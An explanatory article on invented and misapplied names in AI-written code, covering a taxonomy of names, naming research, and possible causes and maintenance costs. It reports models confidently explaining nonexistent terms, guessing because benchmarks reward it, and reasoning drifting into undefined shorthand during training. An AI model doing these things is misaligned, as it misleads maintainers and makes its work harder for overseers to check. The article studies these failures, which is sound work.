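# Invented technical names in AI-written code: how to tell them from established terms

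## What makes a name in code established, local or invented

An invented technical name is a word in a program, or in the notes around it, that reads like standard vocabulary but either refers to something that does not exist or has never been defined. Programmers have always let a few such names into their code. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write them as fluently as real ones. A growing share of code comes from coding agents, language models that read files, edit code and run commands with little step-by-step direction. People who maintain that code have to work out which names are established terms they can look up, which are specific to the project, and which are invented.

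The function below, written in Python for an imaginary online shop, sends part of an order to the warehouse.

```python
import base64
import requests

from shop.orders import Kitbag
from shop.settings import WAREHOUSE_URL

def send_kitbag(kitbag: Kitbag, token: str):
    """Send one kitbag to the warehouse, within its echo budget."""
    token_hash = base64.b64encode(token.encode())
    return requests.post_json(WAREHOUSE_URL, kitbag.items, token_hash)
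```

Names such as `send_kitbag` and `token_hash` are identifiers. A programmer or a model gave them to a function and a variable, and could have chosen others. The line in triple quotes serves as a comment, text for human readers that does not change what the function does. `requests` is a package, a bundle of reusable code that a project installs by name. Projects install packages from a registry, or public index, such as PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript and crates.io for Rust. The functions, classes, parameters and options that a package provides are its library features.

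Five of the names in the fragment illustrate the differences. `base64` is a standard way to write binary data as text, and Python comes with a module of that name. `Kitbag` is the shop's own word for the items of one order that travel in one parcel, as a note in `shop/orders.py` explains. The package `requests` is real, but it has no function `post_json`; the real one is `requests.post`. "Echo budget" has no meaning, but it sounds right because engineers who run large services use the term "error budget" for the amount of failure they will tolerate. "Hash" is a real term used in the wrong place. Nobody can practically recover the original data from a cryptographic hash, but anyone can reverse base64 with a single call, so a colleague who trusts the name `token_hash` might write the shop's secret token into a log file.

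A name can follow common naming patterns and still be invented. *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (Tamura and Tsugawa, 2026) compares GitHub projects that mention an AI tool, such as Claude or Copilot, in any commit message with projects that don't. All were created in September 2025, and they cover six programming languages. The projects that mentioned an AI tool tended to have longer identifiers and, in several languages, followed that language's common naming patterns more closely. The comparison covers length and pattern, not meaning, and a mention of Claude does not prove that Claude wrote the code. Still, the results give no reason to expect AI-written names to look odd.

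It can also be hard to recognize a made-up term just by looking at it. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built more than 60,000 nonexistent terms and titles by recombining pieces of real ones, so that "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". They discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Two fluent English speakers then rated terms for plausibility, and their ratings of the made-up terms did not differ significantly from their ratings of rare real ones. The study had only two raters, and the terms came from medicine, science and law, not programming.

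### Two questions that sort names

Since a name's appearance settles so little, names have to be sorted by what they point to. If a name points to something outside the project, we check whether that thing exists and whether the code uses the name with the same meaning. If it doesn't point outside, we check whether the project itself defines it. The answers give five kinds of name.

| Kind | Points outside the project? | What a search finds | Example | Usual symptom |
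|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established term | Yes | The thing exists and means this | `base64` | None |
| Local term | No | The project defines it | `Kitbag` | A newcomer looks it up once |
| False reference | Yes | The thing does not exist | `requests.post_json` | The installation fails, or the program stops with an error |
| Undefined coinage | No | Uses of the word, but no definition | "echo budget" | The program runs; readers guess |
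| Misapplied term | Yes | The thing exists but means something else | `token_hash` | The program runs; readers expect the wrong behaviour |

"Invented name" covers false references and undefined coinages. A misapplied term is not invented, though it can do as much harm.

It is easy to tell whether the name of a package or library feature refers to something outside the project, because the code shows where it should come from. `requests.post_json` can only mean a function in `requests`. Ordinary words are harder. Nothing in "echo budget" identifies an outside source, but a reader who takes it for a standard term will look for one anyway. It makes sense to search for such a term outside the project, then inside it, and to treat it as an undefined coinage if neither search finds a meaning. Some terms, such as "seam" and "blast radius", are borderline because one programmer knows a published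 meaning and another thinks the term is invented.

"Define" also has two senses in programming: to give a name a value, and to explain what the name means. Only the second helps the reader. The line `echo_budget = 3` gives the name a value, so Python can use it, but the reader still doesn't know what there are three of. The line `total = price + shipping` does both, so it needs no further explanation.

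Researchers study part of this problem as hallucination, which is plausible but untrue output from a model. They disagree about what counts as hallucination in code. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 60 papers in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* and defined it broadly as code that is grammatically correct but has the wrong meaning, will not run, or does not match the request. They concede that this definition makes hallucinations hard to tell from ordinary mistakes, and suggest that unfounded confidence sets hallucinations apart.

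*An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition that fits names better. It counts code as a hallucination when the code would work if the imagined functions or arguments existed. A missing bracket is therefore an error but not a hallucination. Another advantage of this definition is that Python itself reports many cases. It raises a `ModuleNotFoundError` for a package that does not exist, an `AttributeError` or an `ImportError` for a function that the library never had, and a `TypeError` for a parameter that the function does not accept.

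However, the error may come late. The shop's `requests.post_json` will import cleanly and fail only when somebody sends a kitbag. An undefined coinage never raises an error, so a count of hallucinations based on these error messages will miss every one. The closest description of coinages is in tropes.fyi, a practitioner's catalogue of habits in AI-written prose. Its entry *Invented Concept Labels* lists compounds such as "supervision paradox" and "workload creep", in which a model attaches an abstract noun to a subject word and then uses the result as if someone had already defined it. The entry gives no counts, and it concerns essays, not code comments.

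### Why a new name is no fault

Programmers were constantly coining names before coding agents existed, so a reviewer shouldn't distrust a name just because it is unfamiliar. In *Big Code != Big Vocabulary* (2020), Karampatsis, Babii and colleagues examined 13,362 Java projects and found more than 11 million distinct words, a quarter of which occurred only once. Over 40% of the words in a separate set of test projects were not in this vocabulary. The counts include words from comments and text strings as well as identifiers, but the researchers interpret the result as a sign of how many new identifiers developers create.

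People also seldom choose the same word for the same thing. Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987), in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, studied the words people spontaneously used for objects and actions in five areas of computer use. In every area, two people favoured the same term less than 20% of the time, so a program that accepted only its designer's word would reject more than four in five first attempts. Brennan (1996), in *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog*, gives the range in those experiments as 7% to 18%. To get rid of a file, people might try "delete", "erase", "kill" or even "trash". She also cites a finding from the same work that is relevant to misapplied terms. In an application with only 25 commands, two people who chose the same word meant the same command by it just 15% of the time.

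Names in code vary even more than that, as Feitelson, Mizrahi and colleagues (2021), in *How Developers Choose Names*, found. They gave 234 developers and students short programming scenarios and asked them to name the variables, constants and functions. Most participants were native Hebrew speakers who also knew English. Many of them read the scenario in Hebrew, so that the description would not hand them English words to copy. To estimate the chance that two developers would pick the same name, the researchers squared each name's share of the answers and added up the squares:

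P = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²

The chance that two people chose the same name was highest for the data structure representing a maze in which a mouse looks for cheese. Of the 35 people who read the Hebrew version of this scenario, 28 gave the same name and the other seven each gave a different one, so the chance of a match was 0.8² + 7 × (1/35)², or about 65%. A constant for the maximum number of benefits that a credit card earns in a month was far more typical. For that constant, 44 people produced 35 different names, and the chance of a match was 3.4%. The median over 47 such cases was 6.9%.

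A description might still leave people unsure what they are naming. *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments* (Alpern, Lazer and colleagues, 2024) removed most of that doubt by showing participants code with single letters in place of the variable names. The median chance that two participants chose the same name was 6.0%. *Using Non-Verbal Expressions as a Tool in Naming Research* (2021) kept the description but replaced its key words with emojis, and the median was 4.9%.

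Alpern and colleagues also looked into why the names differ. One of their variables held the points that a quiz awards for each correct answer. 95% of people included the idea of a score in the name, but some tied the points to the question and others to the answer, and only some included "correct". `points_per_question` and `correct_answer_score` are both reasonable results. With agreement this low, a reviewer learns almost nothing about an AI-written name from thinking "I would have called it something else", because the reviewer could say the same of a name chosen by nearly any colleague.

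People are better at understanding names than at choosing them. When Feitelson and colleagues asked what `arrangeFilesByName(files)` does, 98 of 100 people said that it sorts files. But for `pay(hours, rate)`, 49 thought that the function calculates a sum and 36 thought that it transfers the money. Every word in `pay(hours, rate)` is ordinary English, yet a programmer who guesses wrong could pay someone twice.

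Local terms often begin in conversation, which helps explain why people can miss that a term is undefined. In experiments that Brennan describes, pairs of people who could not see each other matched picture cards by talking. They soon settled on labels such as "the rainbow fish", and often kept using them when "fish" would have been enough. In one study, separate conversations produced the same label for a common object only 10% of the time. People also picked up words from computers. When using a simulated text interface, they adopted the system's term 37% of the time after it had understood their own term, and 94% of the time after it had asked whether they meant its term. A developer who spends an afternoon with a coding agent could plausibly pick up "echo budget" in the same way, without noticing that nobody else knows the term.

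### A test for sound names

`Kitbag` and "echo budget" are equally new, but a later reader can look up only one of them. As a working test, then, a name is sound if a later reader can find its meaning in a source other than the model that wrote it.

The source needed to support a name depends on the kind of name. A package needs its registry entry and documentation, and a library feature needs the documentation or source code of the installed version. An established term needs a standard, a textbook or a record of how other people use it, and the code has to match that meaning. A local term needs a definition in the project, which can be a comment, self-explanatory code or an entry in a glossary (a project file that gives each local term one meaning). Gao and colleagues point out that hallucinations are harder to detect in private codebases, where public data are lacking, so the project's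 own definitions matter more there. A model may draft such a definition, and once it is in the project, every reader can compare the same text with what the code does.

Asking the model instead is unreliable. Jung and Gonen tested six widely used open models on nonexistent terms and titles. The models treated them as real in 16.2% of cases when asked whether they existed, and explained them in 33.4% when asked what they meant. For Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, tested on a smaller set of terms, the rates were 6.3% and 41.6%. A maintainer puzzled by "echo budget" would ask what it means, which is the kind of question that more often produced a false answer. The researchers noticed that web search often helped chatbots decline to explain such terms, but the answer then rests on an outside source.

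A model's failure to recognise a word is also poor evidence that the word was invented. Across models and types of question, the rate at which models declined to answer about nonexistent things had a correlation of 0.78 with the rate for rare real things, compared with 0.31 for common ones. A model may therefore fail to recognise a real specialist term from accounting or hospital logistics, which is better checked in a handbook for that field.

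## Why language models coin names

Nobody appears to have traced a term like "echo budget" to its origin inside a model. Researchers have studied several processes that could produce such terms, though mostly outside programming, and users have proposed others. Some of these explain false references such as `requests.post_json`, while others fit undefined coinages better. A single name may have several causes. Here, an explanation counts as demonstrated if a proof or an experiment shows the effect in language models, supported indirectly if the evidence comes from a related task, and conjectured if it fits what people have seen but has not been tested.

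### Names assembled from fragments

A language model writes in tokens, which are pieces of text such as a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. At each step, it uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, and the software running the model picks one. A long name takes several of these steps. The model learns to compute the probabilities by training on an enormous amount of text and code.

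The shop's `requests.post_json` shows how a series of plausible choices can produce a call to a function that doesn't exist. Suppose a model has written `return requests` in a function that should send a list of items to the warehouse. The probabilities below are illustrative, and a real model may divide the text differently.

| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Why the token is plausible |
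|---|---|---|---|
| `return requests` | `.` | 0.98 | A dot nearly always follows the package's name |
| `requests.` | `post` | 0.70 | `post` is the usual function for sending data |
| `requests.post` | `_` | 0.06 | Python programmers join words with underscores |
| `requests.post_` | `json` | 0.60 | JSON is a common text format for such data |
| `requests.post_json` | `(` | 0.95 | A bracket follows the name of a function |

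Multiplying the five probabilities gives 0.023, so the model would write the nonexistent function about once in 43 attempts. If an opening bracket had a probability of 0.90 straight after `requests.post`, the model would write the real function in about 62% of attempts.

Once a model has written `requests.post_`, every continuation is wrong, because no function in `requests` has a name that begins with `post_`. The probabilities of the next token still have to add up to one, so some continuations will be likely anyway. `json` is a sensible choice, since WebTest, a package for testing web applications, has a `post_json` method. The calculation doesn't check the name against a list of the functions in `requests`.

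A strong model would rarely make this mistake. `requests` is one of the most popular Python packages, and the training text contains so many calls to `requests.post(` that the underscore's probability would be far below 0.06. For a package with a few hundred users, there is much less text to lower the wrong token's probability.

Language models can coin undefined names by extending a familiar naming pattern. Engineers write about error budgets, latency budgets and retry budgets, so "budget" is a plausible token after almost any noun for something a system should limit. Nothing marks the resulting compound as new rather than established.

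Models produce text token by token, but there is only indirect evidence that this accounts for invented names, such as the resemblance between invented package names and real ones. The explanation may also be incomplete, for two reasons. First, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that people also produce one word at a time, so the order of writing can't explain the errors. They attribute the errors to fitting a model to the overall distribution of text. Second, a model may plan a name before it starts writing it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, wrote rhyming poems. In about half of the poems, they found internal activity for possible rhyme words before the model had started the line. A model could likewise plan `post_json` before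 it writes `post`.

### Training and tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues' own explanation starts with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They assume that every statement in this text is true and show that the model will still produce false ones. Their proof compares writing with an easier task: sorting statements, half of them valid and half of them random errors, into the right groups. Any model can do this sorting. We count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/w, where w is the number of plausible but false statements. A model that sorts badly must then also write badly:

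writing error ≥ 2 × sorting error − v/w − δ

The number of valid statements, v, is usually much smaller than w. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model's output and the training text exceed the 1/w threshold. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its training score just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

Sorting is hardest for facts that follow no pattern. Knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help anyone work out the next person's. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues relate the error rate to the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once, which they call the singleton rate, or sr. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next thing will be new. If many birthdays appear only once in the training text, many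 others probably don't appear at all, and the model can only guess them. With N training examples and at least m wrong answers to each question, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers. If 20% of a billion training examples are singletons, the two middle terms of the formula each subtract about half a percentage point from that 20%. A model with a δ of zero would therefore get at least 19% wrong, which the researchers round to 20%. They also describe an algorithm whose error rate barely exceeds the singleton rate (sr), so nobody can raise this lower limit by much.

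Names in a software library are partly arbitrary, like birthdays. The `post` function in `requests` could have been called `send`, and a parameter that appears in only one forum answer is a singleton. But library names also follow patterns, which help a model guess names it has never seen but also make a wrong guess look right when a library departs from the pattern. The formula assumes that each answer is independent of the others, so it doesn't predict how often models will get library features wrong.

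The theory is even harder to apply to new local terms. It grew out of an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which counts a statement as a fact if it could come from the source of the training text and as a hallucination otherwise. *Innovation* (2026) explains that this framework has no notion of truth based on meaning. Even a good note defining `Kitbag` would therefore be a hallucination if no such note could appear in the source.

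The second half of the argument concerns post-training, when developers turn the text imitator into an assistant, and the tests they use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average, while answering "I don't know" earns zero. Kalai and colleagues found this kind of scoring in nine of the ten popular tests they examined, including SWE-bench, which counts a code change as correct if it passes the project's automated tests.

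"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model a confidence threshold and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match it. With a threshold of 90%, a right answer would earn one point, a wrong answer would lose nine, and "I don't know" would score zero. A model with a probability p of being right would score p − 9(1 − p) on average if it answered, which is above zero only if p is greater than 0.9.

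Scoring like SWE-bench's can penalize false references but not undefined coinages in comments. If an automated test runs a line that calls the nonexistent `requests.post_json`, the change fails. But a change whose comments mention an undefined "echo budget" scores the same as it would with clear comments. The score gives developers no reason to train models not to use such terms, even if they adopt the proposed penalties.

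The mathematical results hold under their assumptions. The claim that models keep guessing because guessing raises their test scores is a good argument about incentives, but it has only indirect support as an explanation of invented names. The argument is also weaker for coding agents than for chatbots, because an agent can open the installed package and read the function's name. The same scoring rewards this lookup if it makes the code change more likely to pass.

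### A familiar library, an unfamiliar function

Chatbots sometimes decline to guess, and researchers have found part of the reason. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", using a name unfamiliar to the model. As a plain text completer, the model continued with "pickleball". When a user asked the question in a chat, it apologised and said it could find no record of such a sports figure.

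To see what had changed, the researchers built an approximate copy of the model from "features", units of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. One group of features pushes the model towards saying it can't answer, and any chat question seems to activate this group by default. Features for familiar names and known answers suppress it. Michael Jordan's name activates those features, so the model answers "basketball".

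When the researchers then boosted the "known answer" features for Michael Batkin, the model named a sport seemingly at random, once giving chess. When they suppressed those features for Michael Jordan, the model sometimes responded with words such as "Hypothetical". Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had earlier found internal signals for whether a model recognises an athlete or a film. These signals were present in a base model, before chat training, but they also affected whether the chat version refused to answer.

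This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the "known answer" features. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined without any intervention when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and a co-author of the study.

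Similarly, a model might be less likely to reject a nonexistent function if it is attributed to a very familiar package, such as `requests`. Jung and Gonen found that declining questions about nonexistent things correlates with declining questions about rare real ones, which fits the idea that models respond to familiarity rather than existence.

The evidence for this effect comes from questions about people and similar subjects in older models, so it supports the explanation of false references only indirectly. The account is incomplete even for people. Lindsey and colleagues often had to push features far beyond their normal activity to change an answer, and they say their method gives a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. The account explains undefined invented names less well, because nobody asked the model what an "echo budget" is, so there may have been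 no question for it to decline.

### Words that raters prefer

Post-training often includes human feedback. Raters compare two answers, and developers train the model to produce more answers like the ones the raters prefer. If raters even slightly prefer impressive vocabulary, this training could make the model use it habitually.

In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024, presented at COLING 2025), Juzek and Ward looked for words that ChatGPT overuses. They compared summaries of biomedical papers from 2020 and 2024 and listed 50 words whose use had jumped for no obvious reason. "Delves", for example, rose from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words. When they had ChatGPT-3.5 write similar summaries, it overused 21 of the 50 words.

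To look for the cause, the researchers compared two versions of Meta's Llama 2, only one of which, the chat version, had gone through fine-tuning and human feedback. The chat version predicted ChatGPT's summaries more easily than human ones, while the base version predicted them slightly less easily. This suggested that the later training was responsible, but not necessarily the raters' preferences. When 201 people in India chose between summaries with and without the overused words, they showed no significant overall preference. They disliked summaries with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because the word already had a reputation.

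The follow-up found a small effect in the expected direction. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where AI companies often hire raters. Participants chose between two summaries of similar length in each of 30 pairs. One summary in each pair had more of the words that Llama uses more often after training on human feedback. Of the 4,039 ratings left after the researchers removed careless participants, 52.4% favoured the summary with more of these words. When that summary contained "nuanced", 46.6% favoured it.

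OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives more direct evidence that a reward can create a verbal habit. OpenAI's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. When OpenAI checked the reward used to train this setting, it found that the reward scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem in 76.2% of datasets.

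During training, the two words also became more common in answers written without the Nerdy instructions, by almost the same proportion. OpenAI thinks later training spread the habit further by reusing text the models had written, and it found many examples of both words in GPT-5.5's training data. This evidence comes from an audit of training records, not a controlled experiment, but it links a specific reward to the habit.

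None of this shows where coined compounds come from. "Delve", "nuanced" and "goblin" are established English words, and the studies of "delve" and "nuanced" looked at biomedical summaries, not code. Their method also relies on counting frequent single words, so it would miss "echo budget", which combines two ordinary words and might occur in only one project. Research has shown that raters can favour certain words, and rewards can probably spread them, but it is a conjecture that raters' preferences lead models to coin new terms.

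### Shorthand from long training runs

Coding agents are also trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training reinforces the behaviour that led to success. These attempts can be very long, and most of their text is reasoning that the model writes for itself before acting. If the reward depends only on the result, the model isn't rewarded for writing reasoning that a person can follow.

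Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model released in June, reports that long attempts at a few kinds of task led to invented jargon, strange punctuation and emojis. Anthropic used older models to summarise several hundred thousand training transcripts, and researchers reviewed the summaries. The most extreme case was a card puzzle. Near the end of training, the model's reasoning about it began in ordinary language and, in most long attempts, gradually became incomprehensible. The printed extract uses "chunk-cap" and "rotator-slot" without defining them, so someone who hasn't followed the whole attempt can't tell what they refer to.

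According to the system card, the model's reasoning outside such extreme cases is also somewhat denser than that of earlier models, with more jargon and clipped phrases. People who tried the model before its release complained that its writing was dense and hard to follow in places, and that it explained what it was doing less often.

The idea that this private shorthand ends up in code and comments remains a hypothesis. Anthropic notes that the model typically returned to normal language shortly before it replied to a person or made a tool call (a request to run a command or edit a file). Coding agents usually change files through tool calls, so a complete return to normal language would keep the shorthand out of the code. But "typically" allows for exceptions, and the testers' complaints show that some final text was hard to read, though they don't mention invented names. A direct test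 would be to list the undefined terms in a model's reasoning and count how many also appear in the files it changes.

It is also uncertain how much the jargon resembles a new vocabulary. The blog post *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?* reproduces the card-puzzle extract and tentatively interprets it as compression rather than a language. That reading would fit "echo budget" too. A model might use the phrase as shorthand for a longer idea, such as the number of times the shop may resend a kitbag, and then omit that idea from the comment.

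### Labels that return as names

A name can also come from the user's prompt. The blog post *When Prompt Labels Leak Into Code* (2025) describes how a programmer drafting a note on a program's design asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to use "ultrathink", a word that tells it to think harder. The word "ultrathin" then appeared in the documentation, comments and function names, and `runPipeline` became `ultrathinPipeline`. He searched the conversation and found that he had not typed "ultrathin".

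He suspects that the agent treated a word about how to work as a word about what to build, but says he is guessing. This is only one case, and the agent changed "ultrathink" to "ultrathin", so it did more than copy the word exactly. Still, simple copying and grammar accounted for most of the words in one stretch of a response that Lindsey and colleagues traced. An agent predicts each token from text that includes its plans, notes and open files, so a label in any of them becomes a more likely choice for a name.

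A label in a file may last much longer than the conversation that produced it. Suppose an agent writes "respect the echo budget" in its plan for the shop, meaning that the program should resend an order no more than three times. The agent copies the phrase into the comment on `send_kitbag`, adds a setting, `ECHO_BUDGET = 3`, and writes an automated test called `test_echo_budget_exceeded`. A week later, another agent opens the project without the original plan. It finds the phrase in three places and has good reason to treat it as the project's own vocabulary. It then adds a `remaining_echo_budget` function, which is the fourth use of a term that the project never defines.

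A person could make the same mistake and spread the phrase further. This cycle is a conjecture about undefined invented names, though each step is ordinary behaviour for a coding agent. It would also explain why a name's frequency in a project is weak evidence that anyone has defined it.

### "Claudish" and recent models

Users have nicknamed the English of Claude Code and similar agents "Claudish". In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng describes it as short statements that pack complicated relationships into technical vocabulary such as "gated on" and "load-bearing". He built a translator for it and found that many of the words he had noticed already existed in technical fields he knew less well. He thinks Claudish is distinctive because of how often Claude uses these words, how it combines them and how much it compresses.

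Some users report terms that seem to have no source in any field. One programmer said that Claude Opus wrote about "rotation slabs" when discussing a program's log files, and that he hadn't asked what they were. Others complain that the models invent buzzwords and misuse existing ones. These reports are compatible with Deng's view, because a new compound can be made entirely of real words. "Rotation" and "slab" both have technical meanings, but looking up each word would not explain the pair. If Claude often joins technical words in unusual ways, some of the resulting terms are likely to be new and undefined.

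Users also have their own conjectures about what causes Claudish. Some think the models write mainly for themselves or for other agents. Others think that short phrases reduce computing costs, or that technical language impresses the people who evaluate models.

The habit varies between models. Jadhav (2026) reports in *Claudialect* that one user counted 0.5 uses of "load-bearing" per 10,000 words in Claude Opus 4.6 and 12.0 in Opus 4.7, the next version. He considers one person's count weak evidence for the exact ratio but finds the complaints consistent enough to show a real increase. Users still reported the word in Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. He argues that only a new model really changes such habits, because they come from training. But a habit can survive into a new model. OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins, yet GPT-5.5 still overused the word because its training had begun before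 the company found the cause.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, describes a model that is better at coding and problem-solving. According to early descriptions, its prose has fewer stock phrases and less unexplained jargon than that of earlier Claude models, but longer sentences and fewer paragraph breaks than Fable 5's. Some programmers say they switched from Opus 5 to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because it was easier to read, though people who are happy with a model's prose have less reason to post about it. Nobody appears to have published a count of invented terms for the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

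## What invented names cost in maintenance

Invented names often cause problems for someone other than the developer who accepted them. A false reference such as `requests.post_json` usually causes an error, although attackers can also exploit an invented package name. Invented names that cause no error in Python tend to cause trouble later, when somebody has to find, understand and change the code.

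Nobody seems to have directly measured how much undefined, invented names hinder maintenance. The evidence comes from developers' reports, experiments that change only the names in a piece of code, and trials of how easily people and agents can build on AI-written code.

### Searches that miss the code

Suppose the warehouse's system often goes offline for a few minutes, so the shop wants to resend an order up to five times instead of three. A maintainer new to the code searches for "retry", "resend" and "attempts" but finds nothing useful, because the setting is named `ECHO_BUDGET`. She may read the sending code line by line until she finds the limit, or she may conclude that there is no limit and add her own setting, `MAX_RETRIES = 5`. The old limit still stops the program after the third resend, so her change has no effect, and the project now has two names for one idea.

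Searches fail in human-written code too, because two developers seldom pick the same name. But their names often share a word, as in Alpern and colleagues' quiz experiment, so a second or third guess may work. When an invented name for a retry limit uses the word "echo", hardly anyone would think to search for that word.

Coding agents also rely on text search, often with `grep`, a tool that lists every line containing a given word. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the words in a project change. They took tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems reported in real open-source projects, and disguised the projects in four ways. They replaced each project's own vocabulary throughout, so that `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. They also reworded the problem report, reordered the code within files and rewrote the code near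 the fault.

The four tested models' success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points when all four disguises were applied together. When each disguise was applied alone, the new vocabulary caused the largest drop. The agents used more than 80% of their extra actions to explore the project.

Memorization explains part of this result. Chen and colleagues found clear signs that each model had memorized details of more than 65% of the tasks, so a familiar name could have triggered a remembered fix. On tasks that appeared after the models' release, the disguises still made the agents do more work but didn't lower their success rate. That test combined all four disguises, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the names. Still, it suggests that a strange vocabulary mainly makes more work for agents, if the project uses it consistently.

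### One concept under several names

Agents don't always use names consistently. In July 2026, a Reddit user complained that Claude had started writing "IV" everywhere in an application that used the term `initialVerification`. The user joked that "IV" might mean "intravenous" or the Roman numeral four, and wrote automatic rules to reject such names. In security code, a reader could also take "IV" to mean "initialization vector", a starting value for encryption. This is a single report, known here from a quotation in mcp.directory's *Stop Claude from inventing jargon*, and it doesn't mention a resulting bug.

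A developer who changes the rules for initial verification might search for `initialVerification` and update every result. Any function with only `IV` in its name would keep the old rules, which could cause a bug. *Extracting Conceptual Knowledge to Locate Software Issues* (2025) notes that one concept often appears in a project under several forms, such as abbreviations, and that this can make it harder to connect a problem report with the right code.

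Short names can also slow down a reader who does find the code. In an online experiment with 88 Java developers, *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve…* found that people located a mistake in a program's logic about 14% faster with descriptive names than with shorter, less descriptive ones. The advantage disappeared for syntax errors, which they could spot without understanding the code.

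A second name does more damage when it comes with a second piece of code. For example, an agent might fail to recognise `Kitbag` as the shop's word for the contents of one parcel and write a new class, `ParcelGroup`, that does the same job. If the warehouse later bans lithium batteries and a developer adds a check only to `Kitbag`, orders that go through `ParcelGroup` can still contain them. The tests for `Kitbag` pass, so the developer gets no warning that `ParcelGroup` needs the same check.

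Writing from experience in *The Curse of Six Logins*, Pike (2026) reports that when a project's terms are inconsistent, agents avoid changing what is there and add nearly identical concepts alongside it. His team had a similar problem while building a product that tracks what coding agents cost. Anthropic and OpenAI both report a number called `input_tokens`, but they differ on whether it includes cached input (text the model has already processed). The team ended up with parallel implementations, which it could simplify only after working through a short document that defined its terms.

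Replacing a good word with a synonym can split a project's vocabulary even if no code is duplicated. Brown's *AI Coding Assistants and the Erosion of Ubiquitous Language* gives a made-up example in which a company talks about a "review" and its "score". An assistant, asked to make the names clearer, changes them to `Assessment` and `Rating`. The program works as before, but the developers start using the new words and gradually give them extra meanings. In meetings, the developers and the rest of the company then wrongly assume that their different words mean the same thing.

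Human developers also use different identifiers for the same kind of thing. *Identifier Name Similarities* (2025), an exploratory study of existing code, lists this as a recurring pattern that often appears when developers want a shorter name. An AI agent can do it faster and in more files.

### Words that suggest the wrong behaviour

A misapplied term does the most damage when readers know it well. Programmers call an operation "idempotent" if repeating it has no further effect. Suppose an agent writes a function that sends orders to a warehouse and names it `idempotent_send`, but the function doesn't check whether the warehouse already has the order. A colleague who knows the term sees no need to read the function, and writes code that calls it again whenever the warehouse is slow to respond. Some customers then get two parcels.

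An accurate comment might not prevent the mistake. Feitelson and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers preferred to rely on variable names rather than comments to understand code.

Misleading names can be worse than meaningless ones. In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, Avidan and Feitelson asked nine professional developers to explain six short Java functions from widely used libraries, with the function names hidden. One group saw the original variable names from the start. The other first saw single letters, such as `a` and `b`, and then the real names in two steps.

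For three of the functions, the original names clearly helped. One function finds the first place where any of several pieces of text occurs. Developers who saw the original names understood it in 2 to 7 minutes, while those who began with letters in place of the names needed 12.5 to 22 minutes.

For two other functions, the original names made the code harder to understand. One replaces individual characters in a text, using parameters called `searchChars` and `replaceChars`. Two of the four people who saw those names from the start wrongly decided that it replaces one whole piece of text with another. The other function shortens a text by cutting out the middle, and one of its variables held a number but had a name that suggested text. With the original names, one person gave up after 21 minutes and another gave a wrong answer. Everyone who began with letters instead of the original names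 understood both functions correctly.

The groups were tiny, and the people who began with letters instead of names eventually saw the real ones. But Avidan and Feitelson did not choose the functions for their bad names, and they were surprised by how poor some of the names were.

Language models show a similar weakness. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) gave four models a piece of code and two descriptions, only one of which was correct. They then changed the names in the code without changing what it did. One version used placeholders such as `var0`. Another used names from an unrelated piece of code, and the wrong description was of that unrelated code.

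| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Borrowed names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

The borrowed names reduced GPT-3.5-turbo almost to chance, which is 50%. Three of the models did about as well with placeholders as with the original names, so the lower scores came from the wrong meanings rather than the loss of the right ones. All four models date from 2024, and the effect may be smaller in current agents.

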